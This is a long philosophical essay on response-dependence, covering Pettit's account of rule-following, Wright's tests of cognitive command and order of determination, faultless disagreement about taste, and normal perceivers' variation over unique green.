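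A felt similarity is not yet a rule, because whatever seemed square to the girl would be square. Pettit therefore adds a practice of correction. People intend to talk about the same property, so when they disagree, they assume that something is wrong with one of them or with the conditions. Two people sorting wool by lamplight may put the same ball in different piles, then agree when they carry it to the window. After this has happened often enough, they stop relying on lamplight. People also correct themselves. Someone who notices that a tower looks round from across a valley but square from its foot learns not to judge the shapes of buildings from so far away.

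On this account, normal conditions are the ones "fit to survive practices of resolving discrepancies". Nobody has to list them in advance. The definition refers to what people do when they disagree, so normal conditions are not just those in which people get the right answer.

Agreement may seem too easy to reach here. In near-darkness everything looks grey and nobody argues about colour, but that doesn't make darkness a good condition for judging it. *Response-Dependence Theories* answers that speakers are right to discount a factor if doing so best serves their shared intention to pick out the same objective property. In the dark they couldn't pick out the property at all, because the red wool would look the same as the green.

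People can therefore know the biconditional for "square" by reflecting on this practice, just as they can for "red". According to Yates's more exact statement of Pettit's account, people can know a priori that if they acquire and correct the concept "red" in this way, and if "red" expresses a property at all, then a thing is red if and only if it is disposed to look red to normal subjects in normal conditions.

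It is harder to say whether Pettit has answered Kripke. People have only ever corrected a finite number of mistakes, so a sceptic can ask what makes it true that they distrust lamplight, and not lamplight-before-the-year-2100. Pettit can reply that people can correct mistakes, as they can notice similarities, without first grasping a further rule. This reply relies on dispositions, as Kripke's opponent did, but it allows for mistakes, because the correct answer is the one a person would give in conditions that survive correction, which may not be the one she is disposed to give now. His account does rule out a mistake that everyone would always make and that never led to any conflict. That seems tolerable, since if people always responded to some oval things as they do to square ones, and no measurement or later look ever conflicted with this response, "square" would just name a slightly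 different property.

*A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, Pettit's later restatement, says more about where these abilities come from. Conditioning can make even a simple animal sensitive to the instances of a property. People who act jointly can become aware of the property as something they have in common, and people who teach one another can recognise that if they diverge, at least one of them is not operating properly. Reiland's *Rule-Following II* surveys recent answers to Kripke's sceptic, along with new puzzles from Boghossian and Wright. One worry in this area is that applying a rule to a new case seems to need an inference, and making an inference is already a way of following a rule. Pettit could naturally reply that an animal that has become sensitive to a property can react without inferring anything.

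### Picking out a property without making it

On Christmas Day 1643 Captain William Mynors sailed past an island in the Indian Ocean and named it Christmas Island. The date of his voyage explains why that island, rather than another, has the name, but not why the island exists or has its shape.

Pettit thinks that human responses are related to squareness roughly as the date is related to the island. They determine which property the word refers to, but they do not make that property what it is. If people had lacked both sight and touch, they might never have had a word for squareness, but salt crystals would still have had square faces.

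The mature statement of this view is *Response-dependence without tears* (2002), by Frank Jackson and Pettit. They allow that some concepts name dispositions, as Johnston proposed. But a biconditional can also be a priori when the property is physical, because the word would not have come to name that property if the property had not produced the responses on which speakers rely. Pettit's encyclopedia entry explains this with Robert Stalnaker's distinction between semantics, which pairs words with things in the world, and meta-semantics, which explains why they are paired that way. People's experiences of red belong to the meta-semantics of "red" because they help explain why the word names the property it does.

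The entry restricts the biconditional to properties "available to be named", so the theory does not imply that a property which never affected anyone would have to look some way to us. It adds that some concepts may depend on responses only in part, so that an "only if" replaces the full "if and only if". Pettit recommends the theory to people who want response-dependence without revising common sense too deeply.

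Some realists still reject it. Devitt (2006), in *Worldmaking Made Hard*, treats it as one route to "worldmaking", the doctrine that we partly construct the world we know by imposing concepts on it. He thinks philosophers go in the wrong direction when they draw conclusions about the world from a theory of concepts. This is a serious objection to anyone who argues from "the concept depends on us" to "the thing depends on us", but it is less clear that Pettit does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a realist as someone who denies that everyday objects and their properties depend on anyone's linguistic practices or conceptual schemes, apart from mundane cases such as a carpenter making a square table. Pettit can deny this too, since on his view our practices settle only which property we are talking about.

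Christopher Norris complains in *The perceiver's share (1)* that much of the literature is highly technical and can interest only those who already share its premises. In a 2002 paper, *Realism, projectivism and response-dependence*, he poses a dilemma for Wright and others. He argues that the theory is trivial if it means only that best judgment can't diverge from the truth under ideal conditions, and that if it means more, it leans towards anti-realism, the view that there are no truths beyond our powers of verification. Mathematics is one of his main cases.

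Pettit seems to avoid both halves of the dilemma. His favourable conditions come from a practice that we can describe without mentioning the truth, so the biconditional is not empty. And once "square" names a property, things nobody could ever check can have that property, such as four stars arranged in a square in a galaxy whose light will never reach us. But we can hardly say that those stars *would* look square in conditions that survive correction unless we extend "conditions" to include observers who could never be there. Pettit might do better to say that the biconditional applies directly only to things people can observe, and that "square" applies to other things because they have the same property.

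### Knowing properties only by their effects

Smith and Stoljar (1998) raise a different objection in *Global Response-Dependence and Noumenal Realism*. They accept that the global thesis leaves the world independent of us, but argue that it leads to noumenalism, the view that reality has an intrinsic nature we cannot know. The name comes from Kant, who held that we can't know things as they are in themselves.

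People define "charge", for example, by what charged things do, such as attracting and repelling one another, and they define those terms by others that lead back to things they can see and feel. If two different intrinsic properties could each make things behave in exactly this way, no observation would show which of them was present. If all our concepts pick out properties through their effects on us, the same is true of every property that causes such effects.

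In *Noumenalism and Response-Dependence* (1998), his reply in the same issue of *The Monist*, Pettit accepts that his thesis has this consequence, at least under a plausible assumption. If non-dispositional properties underlie the effects, he says, "we do not know which properties they are". But he denies that this is a problem only for his view. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he expected Lewis's theory of scientific terms to have the same result, and Lewis later argued that it does. On Lewis's account, even a complete physics would define its basic properties by the roles they play in the laws of nature, so we could not learn from it which properties play those roles. This did not trouble Lewis, who asked, "Whoever promised me that I was capable in principle of knowing everything?"

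One might answer that we do know which property it is, namely the one that has those effects. Lewis called this cheating. Ann Whittle defends the answer by pointing out that we identify Napoleon in the same way, through what he did and how he is connected to us. Somebody else might have done the same things, yet nobody concludes that we don't know who Napoleon was. Her comparison suggests that Pettit and Lewis demand an unusually strong kind of knowledge. If so, noumenalism is less alarming than it sounds, because the knowledge we lack of properties is a kind we also lack of people.

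Nathaniel Goldberg (2008) thinks the problem goes further. Pettit treats his noumenalism as a limit on knowledge, not as a claim that there are two sorts of reality. Goldberg argues that on this reading Pettit can't know whether two communities that sort things differently are responding to different properties, or to the same properties in different ways. The communities could find out a good deal in everyday terms, for example by shining light of known wavelengths on the samples and comparing the results. But on the global thesis, the concepts they used to describe those results would also have come from their responses. Goldberg nevertheless thinks Pettit should accept this consequence and keep the thesis.

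So the objection doesn't refute Pettit, but it weakens Locke's contrast between ideas of shape, which resemble something in the object, and ideas of colour, which don't. If the global thesis is true, we can't use that resemblance to explain how we understand "square", because we know squareness, like colour, by what it does.

### What happens to the test

If every basic concept has an a priori biconditional of Pettit's kind, having one doesn't distinguish red from square. We could still look for the difference in Wright's other requirements or in the properties themselves.

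Wright's requirements still separate the two concepts. Pettit identifies the favourable conditions by how people arrive at them, but Wright asks for a substantial description of them. "Square" still fails under such a description, because measuring a shape with a ruler can correct a judgement based on how it looks. Pettit can describe this difference in his own terms. People discount how a shape looks when it conflicts with a measurement, but when two looks conflict over a colour, they usually settle the matter by looking again in better light.

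It is less clear that red still *passes*. People had to find out that lamplight causes disagreements and cloudy daylight mostly doesn't. So they may know by reflection only that red things look red in whatever conditions survive correction, and know from experience that daylight is one of them. Wright could answer that people use daylight when teaching colour words, so nobody fully understands "red" without knowing this. That is plausible for daylight, but perhaps not for every item on his list.

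Pettit's theory also makes it harder for red to meet the extremal condition, because it offers a rival explanation of why judgment and fact match. Unlike the appeal to good eyesight, this explanation does not rest on experience. If "red" came to name its property through things looking red in the surviving conditions, people can know by reflection that their judgments in those conditions will match the property, even though each judgment only tracks a property that was already there. A defender of Wright might reply that selecting the property *is* a way of determining what is red, but then our responses determine what is square in the same sense, and the contrast between red and square disappears again.

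So we can still use Wright's requirements to show how people settle disputes about shape and colour, but no longer to show that colour itself depends on us. For that, we have to compare the properties. Eyja Brynjarsdóttir (2008), in *Response-Dependence of Concepts Is Not for Properties*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, arguing that response-dependence has no metaphysical significance unless we apply it directly to properties. Eline Busck Gundersen, in *Making sense of response-dependence*, argues that the distinctions drawn by Wright, Johnston and Pettit serve different purposes and can supplement one another. That seems right here, since Pettit's theory leaves open whether "red" names a disposition to look red or the physical feature behind it.

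To compare the properties, we ask what each does apart from affecting perceivers. A square peg jams in a round hole because of its shape, whether or not anybody is watching. It is much harder to find something that a tomato, a brick and a scarf all do because they are red, other than look alike to creatures with eyes like ours.

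## Can two people disagree about taste without either being wrong?

If two people look at the same thermometer and one says it reads 18 degrees while the other says 22, we can be sure that something has gone wrong before we know anything else about them. Perhaps one of them stood too far away or misread the scale. Now suppose that Rosa and Tom are eating stewed rhubarb from the same bowl. Rosa says it is delicious, and Tom, who finds it unpleasantly sour, says it isn't. Tom may have a cold, but we can't be sure that anything has gone wrong, because they could both be healthy, attentive and used to rhubarb, and still disagree.

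Wright turned this difference into a test of its own, separate from the order-of-determination test. He restates it in *On Being in a Quandary* (2001). A subject matter has cognitive command if it is a priori that any difference of opinion about it involves a cognitive shortcoming, meaning a fault in someone's information, attention or reasoning. He makes exceptions for vagueness in the disputed statement, vagueness in the standards for accepting it, and differences in how much evidence people want before they form an opinion. The test rests on a comparison with devices that represent things. If two photographs of one scene conflict, a camera was faulty or somebody used it badly. If no single key could fit both of two wax impressions, at least one impression is bad. Wright thinks that anyone who takes our opinions to represent independent facts must accept that conflicting opinions also involve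 a fault.

Cognitive command requires that we can know a priori that disputes involve a defect. Suppose researchers found that everyone who disliked rhubarb had a damaged tongue. Every actual dispute about rhubarb would then involve a defect, but taste would still lack cognitive command, because nobody could have known about the defect by reflection.

### Cognitive command and the order of determination

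Wright's *Replies Part III* lists four separate marks of realism, including the order-of-determination test and cognitive command. The order-of-determination test concerns how the best judgments are related to the facts, while cognitive command concerns what a disagreement between any two judgments reveals. The other two marks are whether some truths could be forever undetectable and whether the facts explain anything besides our opinions about them, as a peg's shape explains why it jams.

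Shape has cognitive command because, when two people disagree about whether a tile is square, one of them has looked or measured badly. But it fails the order-of-determination test, because our judgments track shape without determining it. If Wright's account of colour is correct, colour passes both tests. When two people disagree about whether a ripe tomato is red, we expect to find poor light or unusual eyesight, even though best judgments determine what is red. So cognitive command does not show that the facts are independent of us.

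It is harder to see how a subject could pass the order-of-determination test and lack cognitive command. Suppose Rosa and Tom disagree about whether the rhubarb is delicious, and both meet the C-conditions for judging it. The provisional biconditional then makes the rhubarb both delicious and not delicious, just as it produced a contradiction about the reddish-orange patch. If the biconditional is a priori, it must also be a priori that two people who disagree don't both meet the C-conditions. Wright could again require best opinions to agree, but then nobody would have a best opinion about a dish that people disagree about. Deliciousness seems to depend on our responses if anything does, so it is awkward that it fails Wright's test for judgment-dependence because different people's best judgments conflict.

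Science is a difficult case for cognitive command. Two scientists may interpret the same observations differently because they began with different theories, and each may work as well as anyone could. A realist can say that the scientific method itself has failed to reveal the facts, which would count as a cognitive shortcoming. Wright accepts this reply but admits that it presupposes realism, so the test cannot settle whether realism about science is true.

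### A short proof that someone is mistaken

Kölbel (2003), in *Faultless Disagreement*, defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes something, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. Max Kölbel thinks most people believe that there are such disagreements. The difficulty is that the following claims all seem true of Rosa and Tom, but cannot be true together:

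- Rosa believes that the rhubarb is delicious.
- Tom believes that the rhubarb is not delicious.
- Neither of them has made a mistake.
- Anyone who believes something untrue has made a mistake.

If the rhubarb is delicious, then Tom's belief is false and he has made a mistake. But we said that he hasn't, so the rhubarb is not delicious. Then Rosa's belief is false and she has made a mistake, which we also denied.

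Wright calls his version of this argument the Simple Deduction. It requires only a claim that we can suppose, negate and reason about in the ordinary way, and doesn't assume that the rhubarb must be either delicious or not delicious. If the argument shows that every disagreement involves a fault, then taste has cognitive command just as temperature does, and the test no longer distinguishes anything.

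One response separates false beliefs from faulty methods. A detective who reasons well from planted evidence may form a false belief without doing anything wrong, and perhaps Tom is like the detective. Davis (2015), in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, favours a view of this kind, which Wright once held. On this view, two people can have all the relevant information, use the same standards and form their beliefs without fault, even though only one of them is right.

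But the detective was missing some information, whereas Tom has tasted the rhubarb and missed nothing. Kölbel objects that it is puzzling how a flawless method could have led Tom to a false belief. Wright further objects that we do not think a dish could be delicious without anyone being able to tell. So if the rhubarb is delicious, Tom could have found this out, and since he didn't, his method has a shortcoming and his belief is false.

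### Someone is wrong

A realist about taste accepts the proof and concludes that either Rosa or Tom is mistaken, even if nobody can ever find out which. Wright calls this rampant realism and compares it with the theory of vagueness that Williamson defends, on which words like "red" and "bald" have exact boundaries that we don't know. This kind of view is less plausible for taste. Whatever property "red" names must at least belong to the clear cases, which anyone who understands the word and can see properly has to call red. But there is no flavour that everyone who understands "delicious" and can taste properly has to call delicious, so it is hard to say what could have attached the word to one property rather than another.

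Realism also makes it hard to explain why Rosa and Tom don't lose confidence. If one of them must be wrong, and neither has reason to think their own tongue is more accurate, each should suspect that the mistake is theirs.

A more moderate realist might say that a dish is delicious if well-qualified judges find it so. Wright (2006), in *Intuitionism, Realism, Relativism and Rhubarb*, replies that we don't really believe in qualifications for basic matters of taste. That seems right about rhubarb, though less obviously so about wine. Either way, the proposal implies that Rosa or Tom is mistaken, so it does not explain how their disagreement could be faultless.

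### Nobody is disagreeing

According to contextualism, what "delicious" means in a sentence depends on who is speaking, much as what "nearby" means depends on where the speaker is. Rosa has said that the rhubarb is delicious by her standards, and Tom has said that it is not by his. Both are right, and the proof does not apply because neither has denied what the other believes.

But then Tom's "No" no longer makes sense. If Rosa had said, "I like this," it would be odd for him to answer, "No, I don't." Wright also points out that if everyone else pushed the rhubarb away, Rosa might retreat to "Well, *I* like it." This seems weaker than her original claim, which is puzzling if the two had the same content.

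A contextualist could explain the retreat by saying that Rosa was first talking about the tastes of everyone at the table. But then she was wrong about the others' tastes, so the disagreement was not faultless. Alternatively, Tom's "No" might express a conflict of preferences, which matters if they have to share a dessert. This explains why they argue, but not why Tom seems to be denying what Rosa said.

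Expressivists think Rosa's remark expresses pleasure, as "Mmm!" would, and Tom's expresses distaste. If so, neither is stating a belief that could be true or false, and the proof doesn't apply. The standard difficulty is that "delicious" also appears in sentences that express no pleasure. Someone who hasn't tasted the rhubarb can say, "If it's delicious, Grandma made it." If Rosa then tells him it's delicious, he can conclude that Grandma made it. This reasoning is good only if "It's delicious" means the same thing in both places.

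Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, examines Blackburn's early attempt to solve this problem for moral language. Blackburn proposed that "If stealing is wrong, helping someone to steal is wrong" expresses approval of disapproving of helping if one disapproves of stealing. Someone who accepts this sentence and thinks stealing is wrong, but does not disapprove of helping, then lacks an attitude she would approve of having. Wright objects that, on this account, she has only failed to live up to her values, when in fact she has made a gross error in reasoning. Blackburn has since made other proposals, but Wright doubts that any expressivist has yet found a workable one.

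### True for Rosa and false for Tom

Relativists say that Rosa and Tom disagree about a single claim, which is true or false only relative to somebody's taste. Kölbel, Peter Lasersohn and John MacFarlane all defend views of this kind. Lasersohn's *Relative truth, speaker commitment, and control of implicit arguments* (2009) supports relativism with evidence that does not depend on faultless disagreement, such as how we understand taste words in reports of what people think. In "Tom thinks the rhubarb is delicious", for example, the relevant taste would normally be Tom's. Lasersohn argues that relativism predicts the right readings without the special rules needed by theories that add a hidden "to me".

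Relativists disagree about whose taste determines whether a belief about taste is true. On what Wright calls author relativism, it is the taste of the person who holds the belief. Rosa's and Tom's beliefs are then both true, so neither person is wrong. But Rosa has to say that the rhubarb is delicious and that Tom's belief that it is not delicious is true. Wright (2021), in *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement*, finds this close to nonsense. He also argues that author relativism again removes the disagreement, since Rosa can accept that Tom's belief is true without having any reason to give up her own.

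On MacFarlane's theory, whether a belief about taste is true depends on the taste of whoever is assessing it. Tom's belief is false when Rosa assesses it by her own taste, so they do disagree. But then each has to regard the other's belief as false. MacFarlane could answer that Tom has broken no rule, because he believed what was true by his own taste when he formed the belief. That makes Tom faultless in one sense, but Wright wants Rosa to be able to say that Tom's opinion is as good as hers, and MacFarlane's theory doesn't seem to allow this.

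In *Assessment-Sensitivity and the Manifestation Challenge*, Wright (2016) also presses relativists to say what difference this kind of truth makes to how people speak. One answer is that it affects when people should take back what they said. Suppose Rosa stops liking rhubarb. By her present taste, what she said at the table was false, so MacFarlane's theory implies that she should retract it. On a contextualist theory, she spoke truly about her taste at the time and has nothing to retract.

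Three experiments with more than 740 participants tested predictions like these on ordinary English speakers. The participants used taste words in ways that were consistent with contextualism and inconsistent with MacFarlane's theory. This counts against MacFarlane, who meant his theory to describe how people actually talk. It is less clear that the results support contextualism as a whole, because contextualists still have to explain why Tom says "No".

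Some philosophers have argued directly from faultless disagreement to a theory of what taste words mean. According to *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement*, they have cited it both for and against contextualism, relativism and realism. Kaiser and Rudin (2021) found that people's judgments of whether a disagreement is faultless varied not only with the words used but also with the speakers' characteristics and the study participants' own attitudes to the subject. If Tom were a pastry chef, for example, his "No, it isn't" might sound more like a correction. So a disagreement may seem faultless partly because of what we believe about the speakers, and we can't assume that the meaning of "delicious" is responsible.

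### False without being at fault

Wright has proposed two solutions of his own. In his 2006 paper he accepts the Simple Deduction but denies that it shows that somebody is mistaken. Strictly, it shows only that Rosa and Tom are not both free of mistakes. In classical logic it follows that at least one of them has made one:

*It is not the case that neither Rosa nor Tom is mistaken. Therefore, Rosa is mistaken or Tom is mistaken.*

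Intuitionist logic, which some philosophers of mathematics prefer, does not allow this step. Intuitionists think a mathematical statement can be true only if it can be proved, and they know of no guarantee that every statement can be proved or disproved, so they don't assume that every statement is either true or false. Wright thinks we should be similarly cautious about taste, because nothing guarantees that every question about it has an answer somebody could know. Without the step, Rosa has no general reason to think that one of them must be wrong and that it might be her, so she can reasonably keep her opinion.

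Kölbel had already objected that an earlier version of this solution still rules out faultless disagreement, since Wright can decline to say that one of the two people is mistaken but cannot say that neither is. By 2021 Wright had also come to think that the solution did too little for Rosa and Tom themselves. An onlooker with no opinion about rhubarb may decline to say anyone is mistaken, but Rosa believes it is delicious, so she seems committed to thinking that Tom is wrong.

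Wright's later solution is to deny that believing something untrue is always a mistake. A false belief about the temperature misrepresents something, but he suggests that truth in matters of basic taste need not involve representing anything. If Rosa calls Tom's opinion about taste false, she is saying that she disagrees with it, not that he is at fault.

Wright then needs to explain what governs talk about taste, if it isn't facts about what is delicious. He begins with the difference between "It's delicious" and "I find it delicious". Rosa's enjoyment normally entitles her to say either. But some considerations can count against the first without counting against the second:

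- She enjoys rhubarb on some days and not on others, for no apparent reason.
- Most of the people eating with her dislike it.
- She has just eaten blue cheese, or recent chemotherapy has affected her sense of taste.

Moral considerations can have the same effect on the use of other words, such as "funny". When the comedian Tommy Cooper slid down the stage curtain during a trick, most of the audience laughed until they realised that he was seriously ill. Although they had found it funny, they would no longer have said that it was funny.

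This explains Rosa's retreat to "Well, *I* like it" better than contextualism does, because the two sentences have different conditions of use. But it requires Wright to give up part of his argument in *Truth and Objectivity* that truth is always a standard for our assertions, over and above their being justified. It also raises the question of why Rosa and Tom would bother to contradict each other if neither thinks the other is wrong. Wright looks for the answer in the benefits of a practice of making such claims. One possibility is that it helps people who eat together find food they all enjoy.

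### Concepts that depend on the judge

The accounts of response-dependence in earlier sections mostly refer to the responses of normal people, or of some particular group. Kölbel (2020), in *The Judge-Dependence of Aesthetic and Moral Judgement*, proposes a more general notion that refers to the person who is judging. With the letters changed, a concept F is judge-dependent if it satisfies this condition:

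*It is correct for a person to apply F to a thing if and only if that person is disposed to have response R to it under favourable conditions.*

For "delicious", R is a kind of pleasure in eating. Rosa and Tom can then both apply the concept correctly. They can also make mistakes, for instance by judging the rhubarb after a mouthful of blue cheese. Kölbel's evidence is that we would doubt that someone fully understood the word "funny" if she kept applying it to things that didn't amuse her, even in favourable conditions. But people can apply such words before testing the particular case. Someone who has always enjoyed coffee made from a certain blend can reasonably call the next cup delicious before tasting it.

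Kölbel deliberately leaves open whether Rosa and Tom have opposite beliefs about a single claim, as relativists think, or beliefs about two different claims, as contextualists think. Judge-dependence therefore doesn't solve the puzzle by itself, and anyone who uses it to do so will have to accept the drawbacks of one theory or the other.

It does help with some apparent counterexamples. The judgment that rotten eggs are delicious seems wrong no matter who makes it. Kölbel suggests we may be criticising the taste of anyone who would enjoy them. Fungus the Bogeyman, a character in a children's book, does enjoy them, so he would be applying the concept correctly if he called them delicious. Experts are also less of a problem than they seem. A wine expert can detect differences that most people miss, and her advice can be useful to people who don't share her preferences.

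Kölbel is more doubtful about morality. Rosa can admit that Tom is using "delicious" correctly and still refuse to agree with him. It would be much stranger for her to admit that somebody was correctly calling an act of cruelty good while refusing to call it good herself. Unlike the concept of deliciousness, the concept of goodness seems to require people to approve of the same things.

Kölbel thinks colour concepts are judge-dependent too. Someone who understands "red" applies it to the things that give her a certain kind of experience in good conditions. But we identify that experience partly through standard examples of red things, and he argues that competent judges must therefore agree, at least roughly, about what is red. On his account, both "red" and "delicious" depend on the responses of the person judging, but only "red" requires different people's responses to match. He sets aside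 subtle variations in how colour words apply, for example with a person's age or sex.

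## Is there one correct colour when normal perceivers differ?

Kölbel sets aside small variations in how people apply colour words, but much of the debate about the nature of colour depends on them. The best-studied case is unique green, the green that looks neither bluish nor yellowish. People with normal colour vision disagree, sometimes widely, about which lights and surfaces have this shade.

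### Where people find pure green

In *Variations in normal color vision. II. Unique hues*, Webster, Miyahara and colleagues (2000) tested 51 people with normal colour vision. Each watched a small coloured square flash on a grey screen and chose between two answers, such as "too red" and "too green" when the target was pure yellow. The experimenters varied the hue until they found the point where both answers were equally likely. The observers' pure greens corresponded to wavelengths from 491 to 562 nanometres, while their pure yellows covered only 570 to 580.

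Some of this spread is probably noise. When 31 of the observers repeated the task on another day, their settings for green agreed only moderately with their earlier ones, though their settings for red, yellow and blue were quite stable. But noise can't explain all of it. Among the 26 most consistent observers, no individual's settings for green varied by more than 20 degrees of the hue circle, while the group's settings covered about 45 degrees, from 504 to 560 nanometres.

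Other studies found the same kind of disagreement. In *Color Comparisons and Interpersonal Variation*, Hansen (2016) reproduces figures from a 1968 experiment in which 50 observers placed pure green between 490 and 517 nanometres. Only 15 of them chose the most common setting, 503, so any light that one observer called pure green looked at least slightly bluish or yellowish to most of the others. Kuehni (2004) compared ten experiments with nearly 600 observers and also found a surprisingly large range for green. *Locating the Unique Hues* discusses a study in which the ranges for green and blue overlap, so the same light can look pure green to one person and pure blue to another.

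In *Color realism and color science*, Byrne and Hilbert (2003) attribute much of the variation between normal perceivers to pigments in the lens and the centre of the retina, and some to genetic differences in the light-sensitive cells. The lens also yellows with age, which makes purple things look redder. People who differ in these ways can all pass the standard tests for normal colour vision.

### The argument from variation

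Byrne and Hilbert (2017), in *Color Relationalism and Relativism*, imagine two such people, Brit and Mitt, looking at the same chip in excellent light. It looks unique green to Brit and slightly yellowish to Mitt. Cutter, in *Unknowable Color Facts*, sets out the possibilities for a case like this, each of which has a cost:

- If both see the chip correctly, it seems to be both unique green and yellowish green all over, which is impossible.
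- If neither does, it presumably has no exact shade, and then it is hard to see how it or anything else could have a colour.
- If only one does, it seems arbitrary to say which.

Jonathan Cohen argues for the first option. In *Color Relationalism* he calls the second too sceptical, because the disagreement would remain however good we made the viewing conditions. Against the third, he argues that we can match any physical or psychological fact that favours one perceiver with a corresponding fact that favours the other. Brit and Mitt are both normal by the usual tests, and a majority vote can't settle the matter when no setting has a majority. Cohen concludes that both are right, and that the best explanation is that colours are relative to perceivers and circumstances. He doesn't present this as a proof, but he thinks similar cases strengthen it. The same strip of paper looks greener against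 a yellowish background than against a greenish one, and pigeons can tell apart surfaces that match for us.

Brit and Mitt may both meet Wright's C-conditions and still disagree, which is the same problem the rhubarb case raised for his test. It is also unclear whether exact shades have cognitive command, because neither person seems to have been careless or badly placed.

### Green for Brit, yellowish for Mitt

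On Cohen's relationalist theory, the chip is unique green for Brit and yellowish green for Mitt in these circumstances. These properties are compatible, just as a berry can be poisonous to people and harmless to deer.

If so, why do Brit and Mitt seem to contradict each other when they describe the chip? Cohen answers that colour words usually refer to something coarser, such as being green for whichever perceivers and circumstances are relevant in the conversation. Similarly, "moving at 60 miles per hour" normally means relative to the road, even when the speaker doesn't say so. When Brit calls the chip unique green and Mitt denies it, they can be disagreeing about a coarser property of this kind. People can also be mistaken about these properties. Someone in a car park with sodium lamps may correctly see a car as grey for her in that light, and wrongly conclude that it is grey in ordinary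 light.

This restores the disagreement, but it also seems to restore the question of who is right. If the relevant perceivers are normal people in general, they include some to whom the chip looks unique green and some to whom it does not.

Byrne and Hilbert raise the different problem of explaining what "green for Brit" means. The obvious explanation, that the chip looks green to her, is circular if nothing is simply green, because the "green" in "looks green" must then itself be short for "green for somebody". "Poisonous to Brit" avoids this circularity because it means roughly that eating the thing makes her ill. A relationalist could try to describe Brit's sensation without using colour words, but it is hard to identify that sensation except as the one people have when things look green.

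Other theories also make both people right, but without making colours relative to perceivers. Pluralists, such as Mark Kalderon, think the chip has many colours at once and that different visual systems pick out different ones. Cohen objects that the chip could look different to two people even if their eyes picked up the same range of these colours, because of later processing in the brain.

Mario Gómez-Torrente suggests instead that "green" works like "hot". One person may call water at 35 degrees hot and another may not, because they apply different standards to a single objective scale. But they will agree about which of two baths is *hotter*. Hansen points out that people do not always agree about which of two lights is *greener*. Someone whose pure green is at 500 nanometres will find that light greener than one at 510, while someone whose pure green is at 510 will find the 510 light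 greener.

"Mild" may be a better model, since a day can fail to be mild by being too hot or too cold. People with different ideal temperatures can disagree about which of two days is milder. Yet even people who agree about which light is pure green may disagree about whether a slightly bluer or a slightly yellower light is closer to it, and the wavelengths alone don't settle that. Hansen thinks a defender of objective colours can answer this difficulty.

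### One of them is wrong

Alex Byrne and David Hilbert are physicalists about colour, and they think that Brit and Mitt can't both be right. In *Objectivist Reductionism* (2019), they identify the colours of surfaces with ways of reflecting light. A tomato looks red under a kitchen lamp, in early sunlight and in shade, which suggests that its colour doesn't depend on the lighting. Camouflage would also be hard to explain if predators couldn't detect colours. Surfaces that reflect light quite differently can look exactly alike in daylight, so Byrne and Hilbert identify each shade with a broad type of reflectance rather than one precise pattern.

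They compare Brit and Mitt to two desk thermometers that read 68 and 70 degrees Fahrenheit. We don't conclude that the office has no temperature, or a different one for each thermometer. One of them may be right even if we can't find out which, and both show that the office is comfortable. In the same way, Brit and Mitt can both know that the chip is green. Cutter points out that this also answers the charge of arbitrariness, because the physicalist doesn't have to say which of them sees the exact shade correctly.

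If this is correct, people misperceive exact shades most of the time. Byrne and Hilbert accept this and point out that slight errors about space are common too. Some people misjudge whether a surface is facing them squarely because the images in their two eyes differ in size, but nobody infers from this that surfaces have no orientation.

Michael Tye reached a similar conclusion about a chip that looks "true blue" to John and greenish blue to Jane. He says that God knows which it is, but that we may never know. He thinks this is because evolution equipped people to detect broad colours such as blue, which was useful, but not exact shades. In *True Colors*, Cohen, Hardin and McLaughlin reply that normal people also disagree about broad colours. In a colour-naming study with 34 samples, seven were each called blue by at least one person, but there was 80% agreement on only two of the seven.

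Tye answered that someone who sees an orange surface as red has only missed its yellowishness, not misperceived it. Cohen, Hardin and McLaughlin object in *The Truth about "The Truth about True Blue"* (2007) that this person then can't be relied on to detect orange, one of the broad colours Tye thinks people detect reliably. In their own reply, *Truest blue*, Byrne and Hilbert say more simply that if the chip is true blue, Jane is misperceiving it.

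Cohen's main complaint is that nothing could make Brit right and Mitt wrong. In *Color and Perceptual Variation Revisited* he argues that learning more about eyes and evolution would only tell us in more detail how Brit and Mitt each came to see the chip as they do. Even if we had an extra sense for detecting colours, it might vary between people too, and if its results matched Brit's, we would still need a reason to trust it. Physicalists answer that the chip itself makes Brit right, if it is unique green and she sees it that way. That is true, but it doesn't explain why *this* type of reflectance, rather than the one next to it, is unique green.

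Byrne and Hilbert deny that they have to explain this. "Craggy" presumably names a kind of shape, although nobody can say exactly which one in geometrical terms. But everyone agrees that certain mountains are craggy, and there is no such agreement about which chip is unique green. The thermometers also suit the physicalist better than the perceivers do, because we can test a thermometer in melting ice. Byrne and Hilbert concede that we have no independent test for colour and no good reason to believe of any particular chip that it is unique green. They add that we may still have good reason to believe that some chip is, just as we can know that Professor Plum has been murdered without knowing who did it. But a murder case usually has a body as evidence, whereas our main evidence that some chip is unique green is how chips look to people, and those looks conflict.

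Critics often object that physicalism implies there are facts about colour nobody can know. Cutter argues that relationalists must accept such facts too. Ants can respond to different wavelengths, but according to relationalism, a leaf has a colour for an ant only if the ant has conscious experiences, and we have no feasible way to find out whether it does. So our ignorance about unique green is a poor reason to prefer relationalism.

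Similarities between colours raise a separate difficulty, which does not depend on differences between perceivers. Blue is more like purple than like green, and Johnston holds that the core beliefs about colour include each shade's place in this network of similarities. But Pautz, in *How Does Color Experience Represent the World?*, points out that the typical reflectance of blue things resembles that of green things more than that of purple things. Byrne and Hilbert reply that blue and purple surfaces share a further type of reflectance, bluishness, which green surfaces lack. Pautz answers that the same mismatch arises for other senses, so a reply that covers only colour is not enough.

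In *The Metaphysics of Color*, Watkins and Shech (2025) defend the view that things have their colours independently of how anyone experiences them, but they call it a minority opinion.

### Dispositions and simple colours

A dispositionalist might say that a chip is unique green if and only if it is disposed to look unique green to normal perceivers in normal conditions. As Byrne and Hilbert note, no chip looks unique green to all normal perceivers, so this theory implies that nothing is unique green. Brit and Mitt are then both wrong about the chip, since it looks neither unique green nor yellowish to all normal perceivers. The theory works better for red, because nearly everyone with normal eyesight sees ripe tomatoes as red. A dispositionalist could instead define the shade by perceivers like Brit, but it could equally be defined by perceivers like Mitt, so the theory becomes a form of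 relationalism. Colin McGinn accepted this consequence in 1983, when he imagined Martians to whom the things we see as red look green.

Boghossian and Velleman (1989), in *Colour as a Secondary Quality*, argue that colours don't even look like dispositions. When we switch on the light in a dark room, the colours of the furniture seem uncovered, whereas dispositions would seem activated, like a lamp coming on. A red after-image is harder to explain if colours look like dispositions, because it looks red but also looks like a product of our own eyes that nobody else could see, so it can't look disposed to appear red to other people.

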